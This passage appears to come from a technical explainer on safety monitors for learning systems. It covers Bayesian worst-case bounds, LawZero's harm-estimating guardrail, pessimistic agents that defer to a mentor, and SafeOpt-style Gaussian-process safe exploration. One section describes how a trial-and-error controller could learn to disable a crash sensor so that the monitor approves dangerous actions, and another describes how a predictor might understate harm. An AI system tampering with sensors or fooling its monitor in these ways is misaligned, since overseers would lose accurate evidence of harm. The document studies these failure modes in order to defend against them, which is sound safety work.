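2. The truth's posterior is at least as large as the cautious theory's posterior, because the truth now leads.
3. A theory with no more weight than the truth can match its product only if its probability of harm is at least as high.

So the true risk is no higher than the risk under the cautious theory, here 0.90, and the monitor refuses the landing. The weakness is that this holds only "from some point on". The proof gives no general figure for how much data that takes, so the monitor can't determine whether it has reached that point.

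A learning drone's data aren't independent, since each landing affects which landing the controller tries next, so the posterior probability of the true theory need not approach 1. It is still unlikely to fall very low, because data that make the true theory look very improbable are improbable. The inverse of this posterior does not rise on average. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1, the inverse starts at 10, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 10/200, or 5%. So with at least 95% probability, the posterior never falls below 0.005, however long the drone flies. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times the prior.

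It follows that the true risk is at most the largest product in the table divided by δ times the truth's prior. Here that bound is 0.018/0.005 = 3.6, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

The useful bound uses a cut-off, α. The monitor ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. In the example, calm air always stays. Gusts stay if α is at most 0.08/0.98, or about 0.082, and the downdraught stays if α is at most 0.02.

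If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list at every step, so the highest risk on the list is never below the true risk. The last column below shows this guarantee assuming the true theory has a prior of 0.2.

| α | Theories kept | Highest risk | Verdict at a limit of 0.05 | Guaranteed chance that the truth always stays |
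|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | calm | 0.01 | pass | about 50% |
| 0.05 | calm, gusts | 0.20 | refuse | about 75% |
| 0.01 | all three | 0.90 | refuse | about 95% |

At α = 0.1 the monitor is less cautious than one that averages, because it ignores both of the dangerous theories. Judging by the worst credible theory is conservative only if α is small, and α has to shrink as the list of theories grows. With a thousand equally likely theories and a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.00005, so the monitor has to keep theories that the evidence has almost ruled out.

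### Ten arms that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tried these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden string of ten bits determines the average payout of each arm, and every pull adds random noise. The player starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 strings, updates them after each pull and favours the arms it expects to pay best. If a single payout exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the game ends. The arms that pay best are therefore also the most likely to cause an explosion, just as a company's most profitable option may also be its riskiest. A game lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the monitor forbids all ten arms.

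They compared four kinds of monitor over 10,000 games. One used the average risk, one used the bound for independent data, one used the bound with α at various settings, and one was given the true string, which the others did not have.

With α close to 0, the monitor rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the monitor that used the average, sometimes better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. The bound for independent data, whose assumptions were false here, was about as restrictive as a very small α. For arms with a true explosion risk of 0.5, the monitor usually underestimated the risk at large α, so its frequent overestimates came from arms that weren't very dangerous.

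So the experiment does not show that judging by the worst credible theory is better than averaging. It also tested them under the conditions where averaging works best, because the player's prior was exactly right. The program drew the hidden string from the same uniform distribution the player assumed, and the player knew how the noise worked. The argument for judging by the worst credible theory is about monitors with poor priors, so a fair test would have to give both monitors a misleading prior and compare how much worse each one performs.

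The cheating monitor knew the true risks, but with a limit of 0.1 per pull it often let the machine explode. If every pull carries a risk of 0.1, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. To keep the risk for the whole game below 5%, the limit has to be about 0.2% per pull. A drone that makes thousands of landings needs a far smaller limit, and a monitor that combined such a limit with a small α could permit very little.

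### If the truth is not on the list

All these bounds hold only if the true theory has some prior weight. The same paper gives an example where it has none. A coin is fair, but the only theories with any weight are that it lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands tails 90% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. Once there have been four more heads than tails, the odds are 6,561 to 1. Later, tails will lead by as much, and the monitor will be just as sure of the tails theory.

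If heads means harm, the monitor's estimate keeps swinging between 90% and 10%, while the true risk is always 50%. A small α doesn't reliably help. At α = 0.001 and odds of 6,561 to 1, the monitor keeps only one theory, which is false.

If the data are independent and the true theory isn't among those considered, the posterior concentrates on the theories that come closest to the true one in predicting the data. This is only a partial remedy, because nearly all the data may come from uneventful flights, and the theory that best predicts those could still be far off about the rare conditions that cause crashes.

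Designers can also be cautious about the prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) considers an assessor who can defend only part of a prior, such as 90% confidence that a program fails less than once in 10,000 uses. The method takes every complete prior that fits that statement, updates each on the program's record, and uses the lowest resulting probability that the program will run without failure in its next uses. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. A monitor could treat its theories the same way, which would deal with guessed weights more directly than a cut-off does but would still leave out any theory that nobody thought of.

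More data can even push the monitor away from the truth, because the monitor observes only a record of harm. Suppose two theories differ only in what they count as harm. In one, harm means that the drone has hit something, and in the other, it means that the crash sensor has recorded a hit. As long as the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data changes the odds between them. But if the drone hits something and the sensor fails to record it, the monitor sees "no harm", as the recorded-harm theory predicted. If the real-harm theory gave that record a probability of only 1%, even odds become 100 to 1 against the real-harm theory, which is the one the monitor's designers wanted.

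This matters for a controller that learns by trial and error, because it could learn to disable the sensor to get dangerous actions approved. Bengio and colleagues offer a limited defence. If α is small enough, the monitor very probably keeps both theories for as long as the sensor has never failed. If tampering with the sensor also counts as harm under the real-harm theory, then the worst credible risk of any tampering is high, and the monitor can refuse the first attempt. The monitor has to block that attempt, because once one succeeds, the evidence starts to favour the wrong theory.

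### LawZero's return to the average

Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, which is developing what it calls Scientist AI. LawZero describes this as a predictor trained only to estimate how probable events are, with no aims of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed using it as a guardrail that would block another AI system's action if the estimated probability of harm crossed a threshold.

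That proposal includes one more safeguard for monitors with a poor model. The risk of a crash given a downdraught is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the downdraught. If the monitor's model gives downdraughts almost no probability, both numbers are close to zero and their ratio means little. The guardrail can therefore also reject questions whose premise has a very low probability, which catches some cases where the estimated harm is low only because the model is uninformative.

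Bengio, Richardson and colleagues present a more formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). Their guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it stays silent, and withholds the answer if the log-odds of harm rise by more than a set limit. If the limit is a doubling of the odds, a rise in risk from 0.1% to 0.2% triggers it, and so does a rise from 10% to about 18%. This rule is strict about rare catastrophes, because even a tiny absolute increase can double the odds. It also avoids holding the system responsible for dangers that exist whether or not it answers. But it assumes that silence is the safer choice, and Bengio and colleagues note that settings where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis.

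LawZero has moved from relying on the worst credible theory back towards averaging across theories. The 2026 predictor approximates the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and its caution comes mainly from a limit that designers set low enough to allow for estimation error. This avoids the search for a cautious theory before every action, which the 2024 paper listed as an unsolved problem, but it also gives up protection against errors in the weights given to the theories. The list of theories is now supposed to cover anything that people can express in language, mathematics or code, and so to include the true one.

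The main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically understates harm. To bring about a harmful outcome that is hard to achieve, such a predictor would have to understate the risk in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that these predictors are rare among those that fit the data equally well, and that nothing in training favors them if it never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of fit, multiplied by a factor for how much training might concentrate on them. The proof is short once we assume that both numbers are small, but the support for that assumption is so far informal.

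The theorem defines safety relative to the posterior. The paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, and it does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data. Those are the mistakes that matter for a drone that has never met a downdraught. The 2026 argument may therefore be a good reason to trust a monitor's goals, but the monitor still needs a safety margin for hazards it has too little data to recognise.

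### Too much caution, and a mentor as the way out

A monitor that judges by the worst credible theory can get stuck. If it blocks a drone's landing because one theory predicts danger, the drone never tries the landing, no evidence against that theory comes in, and the monitor keeps blocking it. Bengio and colleagues list this as the first open problem for their bounds: nothing in the mathematics limits how far the bounds overestimate harm.

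They suggest that a mentor, such as a human pilot, could demonstrate harmless behaviour. In the three-theory example, suppose α is 0.01, the air is in fact calm, and a pilot performs the landing that the monitor refused, in the same conditions. One landing without a crash is ten times less likely under the downdraught theory than if the landing were certain to be safe, so it lowers that theory's posterior to about 0.002. The monitor then drops the theory, and the highest credible risk falls from 0.90 to 0.20. The gusts theory is harder to rule out, because a landing in gusts usually succeeds. It takes 11 good landings before the monitor drops that theory too and permits the landing.

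*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a theory of this kind of conservatism for an agent that is itself pessimistic and has no separate monitor. The agent collects the most probable models of the world until they cover a set share of the posterior probability, say 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

At each step the agent also decides whether to let the mentor act. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates how well the mentor would do. If that beats the agent's own worst-case result by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

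Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero. So pessimism need not reduce performance permanently. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between a good option and a poor one, the agent learns to take the good option more than half the time.

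Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened. With high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will not be the first to cause such an event, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. The proof uses a model that is identical to the real world until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. Before the event, this model fits the data exactly as well as the true model, so evidence cannot reduce its weight relative to the true model. If the agent considers a large enough share of the posterior, it always includes this model. The worst case for causing the event is then zero reward forever, so the agent avoids it or leaves the decision to the mentor.

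The required pessimism can be extreme. The chance that the guarantee fails is at most the share of the posterior that the agent ignores, divided by the twin's prior weight. If the true world has a prior of 0.1 and the twin has a thousandth of that, 0.0001, then the agent can ignore at most one millionth of the posterior to keep the failure chance within 1%. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first helps, because the true world then starts with more weight.

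The theorem also covers good events, so an agent that avoids everything unprecedented won't try even a harmless new kind of landing unless the mentor does so first. The approach also requires someone to trust the mentor. The performance results hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long that takes, and Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm except for very simple sets of models. They mention a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which learning from the absolute worst case did more harm than good. In theory, their agent avoids this problem by ignoring the least credible models and asking for help.

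How much caution a monitor needs also depends on how well it can tell safe actions from harmful ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives a formula for a system that ranks actions by their usefulness minus a penalty and always has a safe baseline action available. The penalty is a weight λ times an overseer's warning signal. If the signal is at least κ higher for every harmful action than for the baseline, and no action's usefulness exceeds the baseline's by more than B, then λ = B/κ is enough to prevent all harm.

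With B = 10 and κ = 2, a weight of 5 is enough. A poor overseer with κ = 0.1 needs a weight of 100. Suppose a harmless action is 3 units more useful than the baseline and sets off a faint warning of 0.05. At a weight of 5, its penalty is 0.25, so the system still chooses it over the baseline. At a weight of 100, the penalty is 5, so the system rejects it. Better discrimination therefore reduces false alarms without letting more harm through. But if a harmful action is more useful than the baseline and sets off no stronger a warning, no weight is high enough to stop it.

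## Growing a safe set with Gaussian process confidence bounds

Sorting past decisions into bins gives a monitor a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, but each bin's margin is calculated without data from neighbouring bins. If a drone has landed safely at 1.0 and 1.2 metres per second, those landings are some evidence about landing at 1.1. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that makes this kind of inference and computes how uncertain each one is.

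Let x be a setting the drone can vary, such as its landing speed or a controller parameter, and let f(x) be the resulting safety margin. The function f is unknown, and the drone can measure f(x) only by trying x. Each measurement is noisy. A setting is safe if f(x) is at or above a threshold, and the monitor has to decide which untried settings are safe enough to try.

### From likeness to prediction

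A Gaussian process starts from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how strongly the values of f at two settings vary together. A common choice is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the settings. It equals 1 when they coincide, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. The unit of distance, called the length-scale, is also a choice. It determines how far apart two settings can be before a measurement at one is of little use for predicting the value at the other.

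Before there are any data, the model gives every f(x) a bell-shaped probability distribution with mean 0 and variance k(x, x), which is 1 for this kernel. It treats any group of values as jointly normal, with covariances that come from the kernel. A reading at one setting therefore changes the prediction at all the others, by a fixed formula. After n readings, the new mean and variance at a setting x are

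μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the list of readings, k(x) is the list of likenesses between x and each tested setting, K is the table of likenesses among the tested settings, λ is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings, and readings at settings that resemble x generally get more weight. The variance is its value before any readings, minus the part that the data explain.

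The readings y do not appear in the second formula, so the model's uncertainty depends on where the drone has measured but not on what it found. A surprising reading reduces that uncertainty as much as an expected one would.

The monitor uses the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x), where β sets its width. It certifies a setting if the interval's lower end is at or above the threshold, and the certified settings make up the safe set.

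### One reading, worked through

This example uses the kernel exp(−d²/2), a noise variance of 0.01, a threshold of 0 and a single reading of 2 at x = 0. With one reading, the formulas for the mean and variance simplify to μ = 2k/1.01 and σ² = 1 − k²/1.01, where k is the kernel value between x and 0.

| Distance from the reading | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound, β = 2 | Lower bound, β = 3 | Upper bound, β = 2 |
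|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.78 | 1.68 | 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| 0.8 | 1.44 | 0.69 | 0.06 | −0.64 | 2.82 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 | −0.39 | −1.19 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 | −1.71 | −2.70 | 2.25 |

The lower bound reaches zero where 1.98k = β√(1 − 0.99k²). For β = 2 this gives k = 0.71, so the monitor certifies every setting within about 0.82 of the reading. For β = 3 it gives k = 0.84, which reduces that distance to 0.60. At a distance of 1, the best guess is still well above zero, but the monitor does not certify the setting because the data do not rule out a negative value.

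Even unlimited readings at x = 0 would only increase the radius for β = 2 from 0.82 to 0.83, because the uncertainty about distant settings comes from their distance, not from noise. To enlarge the safe set, the drone has to measure near the set's edge. If it tries x = 0.8 and reads 1.5, the right-hand edge moves from 0.82 to about 1.36, but if it reads 0.3, the edge moves only to about 0.85. The safe set therefore grows quickly where there is plenty of margin and almost stops growing where the margin runs out.

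The caution in this example also depends on the threshold. Far from any data, the interval for β = 2 runs from −2 to 2, so with a threshold of 0 the monitor rejects every setting there. With a threshold of −3, it would certify every setting before the first flight. Designers have to scale the model so that settings far from any data count as possibly unsafe.

### How large β has to be

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, studied the problem of finding the action with the highest reward by trial and error, with no safety constraint. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true f(x) lies within μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every x and after every number of readings, if

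β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

- B is an upper limit on the complexity of f, which mathematicians measure with a norm that belongs to the kernel. A function that changes a lot between settings the kernel treats as alike has a large norm. For the kernel in the example, the slope of f can never exceed B.
- R is the size of the noise. Large errors must be at least as rare as under a bell curve with standard deviation R.
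- γ is the most information that this number of readings could give about f if the drone placed them as well as possible. For smooth kernels it grows very slowly, roughly like a power of the logarithm of the number of readings.
- δ is the allowed probability that the interval ever fails, over the whole run.

The proof splits the error of the mean into two parts. Without noise, the mean would still miss f at untested settings, by up to Bσ(x). Noise moves the mean further, by at most σ(x) times a number that grows when the errors line up with the kernel. Chowdhury and Gopalan limit this number with the same kind of argument that kept the posterior of the true theory from falling very low.

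The theorem treats f as fixed and unknown, not as a random draw from the Gaussian process. It also holds when the drone chooses each setting based on earlier readings. A monitor needs both properties because the real air was not drawn from a prior, and a learning controller uses its past results to decide what to try next.

There is a practical catch. The theorem requires λ in the formulas to be slightly above 1, whatever the real noise. In the worked example, with B = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this makes the model trust its accurate reading so little that it would not certify even x = 0. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, discuss a version that allows λ to match the noise and replaces γ with a number computed from the settings actually tested. With λ = 0.01 and one reading it gives

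β = B + √(ln(1 + 1/0.01) + 2 ln(1/0.05)) = B + 3.26

With B = 2, β is about 5.3 and the certified radius is 0.35, less than half of what β = 2 allows. Cutting the permitted failure probability from 5% to 0.1% would only raise β to 6.3, whereas doubling B would raise it to 7.3. Greater confidence is therefore fairly cheap. The size of the safe set depends more on B, which the designers have to assume. (In practice most of them set β by rule of thumb, which gives up the guarantee.)

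### SafeOpt, round by round

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) turned such bounds into an algorithm called SafeOpt, which looks for the setting with the highest f but tries only settings it has already certified as safe. The part that proposes the next trial acts as the guarded system and the part that certifies settings acts as the monitor, and both use the same Gaussian process.

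The designers supply a finite list of settings, a threshold, a kernel and a limit L on how steeply f can change. Here is how one round goes in the worked example, with β = 2 and L = 2:

1. *Initial safe set.* The designers name at least one setting that they know to be safe. Here it is x = 0, where the first reading was 2.
2. *Confidence bounds.* The algorithm computes the interval for every setting and keeps only the part that overlaps with all earlier intervals. Lower bounds can then never fall and upper bounds can never rise. At x = 0 the interval runs from 1.78 to 2.18.
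3. *Lipschitz step.* If f is at least 1.78 at x = 0 and cannot fall by more than 2 per unit of distance, it stays above zero for a distance of 1.78/2 = 0.89. The algorithm adds all settings within that distance to the safe set.
4. *Expanders.* These are certified settings that might enlarge the safe set. The algorithm asks what would follow if the true value were as high as the upper bound. At x = 0.8 the upper bound is 2.82, which would certify settings up to 1.41 further out, so x = 0.8 is an expander.
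5. *Maximisers.* These are certified settings that might be the best one. A setting qualifies if its upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. Since 2.82 is more than 1.78, x = 0.8 qualifies here as well.
6. *Next query.* Among the expanders and maximisers, the algorithm picks the setting with the widest interval. In the example that is at the edge of the safe set. The drone tries it, the model takes in the reading, and the next round begins at step 2.

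The search can stop once the widest of these intervals is narrower than a tolerance ε. The algorithm then recommends the setting with the highest lower bound.

Engineers can also skip the Lipschitz step and certify a setting from its own lower bound, as in the table above. They then don't have to guess L, but the safe set in the example reaches 0.82 instead of 0.89. The Lipschitz step helps more with the larger β of 5.3, where it certifies settings up to 0.73 away, while the lower bound alone certifies them only up to 0.35.

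### Why the queries stay safe

Sui and colleagues prove in their main theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm tries is safe and the setting it recommends after a finite number of rounds is within ε of the best one that a cautious search could have reached. The theorem assumes that the initial settings are safe, f has limited complexity and slope, the noise is bounded, and β is large enough.

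The safety half has a short proof. Suppose that every interval contains the true value, which the choice of β makes true with probability at least 1 − δ. The initial settings are safe by assumption. Now suppose that every setting certified so far is safe, and that the algorithm adds a new setting x′ because of an old one, x. Then

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L × distance ≥ (lower bound at x) − L × distance ≥ threshold.

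The first step uses the limit on the slope, the second uses the interval, and the third is the rule for adding a setting. So x′ is safe too, and by induction so is every setting the algorithm tries. Safety doesn't depend on how the algorithm chooses among certified settings, which is the property that Hsu and colleagues proved for monitors with a fallback.

The proof of the second half relies on a limit to the total information that queries can provide. While the safe set stays the same, each query goes to the most uncertain useful setting, so the widest interval must eventually shrink below ε. Then either a new setting qualifies as safe, or the search has certified every setting it could reach. Because the list of settings is finite, the safe set can only grow a limited number of times. The number of rounds needed rises with the size of the reachable set and with 1/ε², so halving the tolerance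 ε takes at least four times as many trials.

"Could have reached" is an important restriction, because SafeOpt will normally never cross a band of unsafe settings between two safe regions, even if the far side holds a much better setting. Any algorithm that has to certify each step from its neighbours has the same limitation.

The original theorem also used a much larger β than the one above. In the worked example, that β exceeds 130 in the first round, so the monitor would certify nothing beyond the initial setting. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that overly conservative bounds slow the algorithm considerably.

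The experiments compared SafeOpt with two other rules on 100 random functions over a grid of 2,500 settings, with 100 starting points per function and 100 rounds per run. The first rule always picks the setting with the highest upper bound, certified or not, and it tried many unsafe settings. The second picks the highest upper bound among certified settings only. It was about as safe as SafeOpt but found worse settings on average, because it skipped low-value settings at the edge of the safe set that would have helped expand the set.

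The results were similar on film ratings and on recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, where bad electrode settings are often painful. On the film ratings, SafeOpt still very occasionally made an unsafe choice. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because real data may not satisfy its assumptions about f, but the guarantee is weaker in practice than on functions drawn from the model.

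### Tuning a real quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reported the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot. A small commercial quadrotor had to move one metre sideways and settle there within a five-second flight. Two numbers in its controller determined how strongly it reacted to its distance from the target and to its speed. The algorithm could choose among 10,000 combinations of the two, and the researchers deliberately included some that would certainly crash the vehicle.

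The search began from a stable but sluggish controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues counted a trial as safe if it did not perform significantly worse than this controller. They had to set the threshold slightly below the controller's performance, because otherwise the algorithm could not have certified even the nearest alternatives. They left out the Lipschitz step and fixed β at 2. They set the length-scale to 0.05 in a range 0.7 wide, so each flight gave evidence only about quite similar settings.

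After 30 flights the algorithm had found a controller with a fast, smooth response, and no flight had fallen below the threshold. The first three trials were close to the starting point. Later ones spread towards the edges of the safe set, and then the search concentrated around the best settings. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which has no safe set, would have begun with the most uncertain combination of settings, which makes the vehicle unstable.

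Thirty successful flights are too few to establish a low failure rate. If they had been independent trials of equal risk, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate would still be nearly one in ten. The comparison with the unconstrained search is more informative, because that search would have failed on its first attempt.

*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the method to several safety constraints at once, each with its own function to learn. A setting enters the safe set only if the lower bound of every safety function is high enough. An experiment with a more sophisticated controller showed why the extension was needed. The researchers again defined safety by performance alone, this time measured as how closely the vehicle followed its target. Aggressive settings scored well on this measure but amplified sensor noise,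 and the researchers ended the experiment after a serious crash.

The monitor guarded the wrong quantity, as the one on American Airlines Flight 903 did, so the crash doesn't show that the confidence bounds were wrong. Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a second constraint, that the vehicle should never rotate faster than 0.5 radians per second. This left little room, because the manoeuvre itself takes about 0.4 radians per second. With both constraints, the search stopped expanding before it violated either.

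They then tuned the same controller to fly a circle with a radius of one metre at one metre per second. The average tracking error had to stay below 0.2 metres, and the limit on rotation still applied. Every setting the algorithm tried kept to both limits. Finally, they added flying speed as an input to the kernel, so that flights at one speed counted as partial evidence about nearby speeds. At each stage the quadrotor flew at the highest speed for which the model could certify some setting as safe. It reached 1.8 metres per second, where the best settings only just satisfied the limits and any higher speed would have violated one.

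All of these experiments tuned only two numbers at a time. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that the method mainly suits problems with few dimensions, because with more dimensions the search takes a lot of computation and a suitable kernel becomes hard to choose. They also kept the kernel fixed. Refitting it to data that the algorithm has selected can produce confidence intervals that no longer contain the true function.

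### Planning a way back

SafeOpt treats each flight as a single trial, and nothing intervenes while the drone is in the air. To supervise individual commands, the monitor has to predict where a sequence of commands will lead. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) combines Gaussian processes with model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

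The designers begin with a rough physical model, and the Gaussian process learns the difference between that model and the real machine. For a known state and command, the interval μ ± βσ bounds where the machine can be one step later. The second step is harder to bound because it can start anywhere in that region. Koller and colleagues enclose all the possible states in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and compute a second ellipsoid that contains every state reachable from the first. Repeating this gives a chain of ellipsoids that contains the machine's whole trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ. The ellipsoids grow quickly unless the plan also includes rules for how the controller will correct deviations along the way.

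A plan passes if every ellipsoid stays within the permitted states and the last one lies inside a region where a simple backup controller is known to work. If the next planning attempt finds no plan that passes, the machine finishes the last one that did and then switches to the backup controller. As in Simplex, the machine is safe because it can always return to the backup, but here the region in which it may operate grows as the model learns.

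They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that has to balance upright with a motor too weak to lift it once it has tipped too far. The model started with 25 measurements taken near the upright position, and the algorithm then looked for the most informative states from which it could still guarantee a return. Plans of four steps gave the best results. Longer plans allow more freedom in principle, but the uncertainty that accumulates with each step can offset this. With one step, the pendulum could barely leave the starting region, while with five, the final ellipsoid was so large that few plans passed, especially early on.

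In a second experiment, the controller made two plans from the same Gaussian process. One was a return path that used the worst-case ellipsoids. The other was a longer path, chosen mainly to gather information for the model, that used a simple approximation of the uncertainty with no guarantee. The plans had to share only their first command. In nearly every case this gave the model more information than a return path alone, and the safety proof still held because it depends only on the return path. These experiments used β = 2 instead of the theoretical value, as the quadrotor experiments did, and they involved no physical machine.

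### When nothing is certified

The methods so far need a safe starting point, and Koller and colleagues' method also needs a backup controller. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) ask what a machine should do if it has no backup and its model is too uncertain to certify any command as safe.

They describe safety with a barrier function, a number that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. For a car following another, they use the distance to the car ahead minus 1.8 times the speed. The monitor requires that this number not fall too fast as it approaches zero. Because the machine's dynamics are unknown, the Gaussian process supplies lower and upper bounds on how fast the number will change under each command.

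If any commands are acceptable according to the lower bound, the monitor passes the one closest to the controller's proposal. If none are, it chooses the command with the highest upper bound, since that one could turn out to be the safest. The machine applies it briefly, measures the result, updates the model and checks again. Capone and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this process again finds a command that is acceptable according to the lower bound before the machine leaves the safe region. They assume that a suitable command always exists, with some margin, and that the machine can measure and update often enough.

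In simulation, a car with no prior model of its own dynamics needed about six seconds of such exploration before it could rely on certified commands, and a quadrotor needed about two. Both stayed safe. In 100 further runs of each system from different starting states, the method failed less often than one that explored with random commands, but both methods failed in some runs when measurements were infrequent. The theorem is an advance, but the safe runs in the detailed examples used a time step of 0.00001 seconds, or 100,000 updates per second, which is far beyond what most robots can do.

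A moving car without a fallback cannot just decline to act when safety is uncertain, so here the monitor uses its most optimistic estimate where its uncertainty is greatest.

### One model, two bounds

Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem limits the error in both directions, so one calculation gives both an upper and a lower bound. A search for good settings can use the upper bound, because an estimate that is too high leads only to a disappointing trial, provided the trial is safe. The monitor uses the lower bound, which is the more cautious estimate.

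The explorer and the monitor can therefore differ greatly in caution while sharing everything else. In the worked example with β = 2, an explorer that followed only the upper bound would next try a setting at a distance of 0.83, just beyond the certified 0.82. Raising β to 3 widens the confidence bounds, which moves the explorer's next setting out to 1.08 and shrinks the monitor's safe set to 0.60.

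As with Liu and colleagues' landing drone, sharing a model is efficient because each of the explorer's trials also tightens the monitor's bounds. The monitor clearly learns more conservatively than the system it guards, and its conservatism is precisely defined and backed by a proof.

But the monitor is not independent of the explorer. Suppose that the drone's margin is 2 at x = 0 but drops abruptly to −1 at x = 0.7. After the single reading at 0, the model's interval at 0.7 runs from 0.30 to 2.80. The monitor certifies the setting because of the lower bound, and the explorer favors it because of the upper bound. Both judgments are wrong because the kernel assumes that f changes slowly. Comparing the bounds could not reveal the error, since both are computed from the same mean and standard deviation.

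The search also makes such an error more likely to matter. SafeOpt tends to choose the most uncertain settings in the safe set, which usually lie near its edge, where the certificate depends least on measurements and most on the kernel. Choosing certified settings at random would select wrongly certified ones less often.

SafeOpt thus meets the demand for conservatism but not for independence. Designers could make the monitor partly independent by giving it its own kernel. Halving the length-scale reduces the certified radius in the example from 0.82 to 0.41, so the monitor rejects the setting at 0.7 from the same single reading. The drone would then need more flights to cover the same range. But if the reading were wrong, for example because a faulty sensor reported 2 when the true margin was −1, the estimates from both kernels would rely on the same false value.

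## When the confidence bounds are wrong

SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the kernel and its length-scale, the limit B on the complexity of the safety function f, and β, all of which the designers assumed before the first flight. Designers can't rely on readings to correct a bad assumption, because the algorithm interprets the readings using the same assumptions. In practice, designers often pick β by rule of thumb, have no reliable way to find B, and sometimes fit the kernel to the same flights they then use it to assess.

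### A β chosen by habit

Published versions of SafeOpt and related algorithms have set β to 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 by generating 100 random functions of equal complexity and drawing 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 readings from each. They gave the Gaussian process the right kernel and length-scale, and checked whether the whole function stayed inside μ ± 2σ.

On average, a function left the interval in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, which means the bound almost always held for some functions and almost always failed for others.

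A wrong bound does no harm if the algorithm never tries a setting where the bound is wrong, so they also ran SafeOpt itself with β = 2. On the worst of 100 functions, 2,862 of 10,000 runs (about 29%) tried at least one unsafe setting. The average across all 100 functions was about 4% of runs.

An engineer who raises β until the failures stop learns that it is too small only when the drone tries an unsafe setting, which the algorithm is meant to prevent. Experience from other tasks is a weak guide when functions differ this much. Tuning in a simulator avoids the crashes, but then somebody has to show that the real f is no more complex than the simulated one.

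If a few crashes are acceptable, tuning β is reasonable, and β = 2 has worked on real robots such as Berkenkamp's quadrotor. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that the algorithms, as used in practice, behave cautiously but do not enforce a hard safety limit.

### What B is supposed to limit

The limit B in the rigorous formula for β applies to the *RKHS norm* of f, named after the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the collection of functions that can be built from the kernel. Imagine f as a sum of bumps. Each bump has the shape of the kernel, is centred on some setting x₁, x₂ and so on, and has a positive or negative height a₁, a₂ and so on. Then

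norm² = the sum of aᵢ × aⱼ × k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i, j.

A single bump of height 2 has a norm of 2. A function that drops sharply needs tall bumps of opposite sign close together, and these make the norm large. Suppose the drone's safety margin is 2 at one setting and −1 at another. With the kernel exp(−d²/2) from the earlier example, the norm has to be at least this large:

| Distance over which the margin falls from 2 to −1 | Smallest possible norm |
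|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 3.4 |
| 0.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.3 | 10.1 |

The function in the last row combines a bump of height 34 with another of about −34, almost on top of each other. A designer who sets B = 2 has ruled out all four functions before the drone takes off. After a single reading of 2 at x = 0, the monitor certifies every setting within 0.35 of that point. If the last row describes the real drone, one of those settings has a margin of −1.

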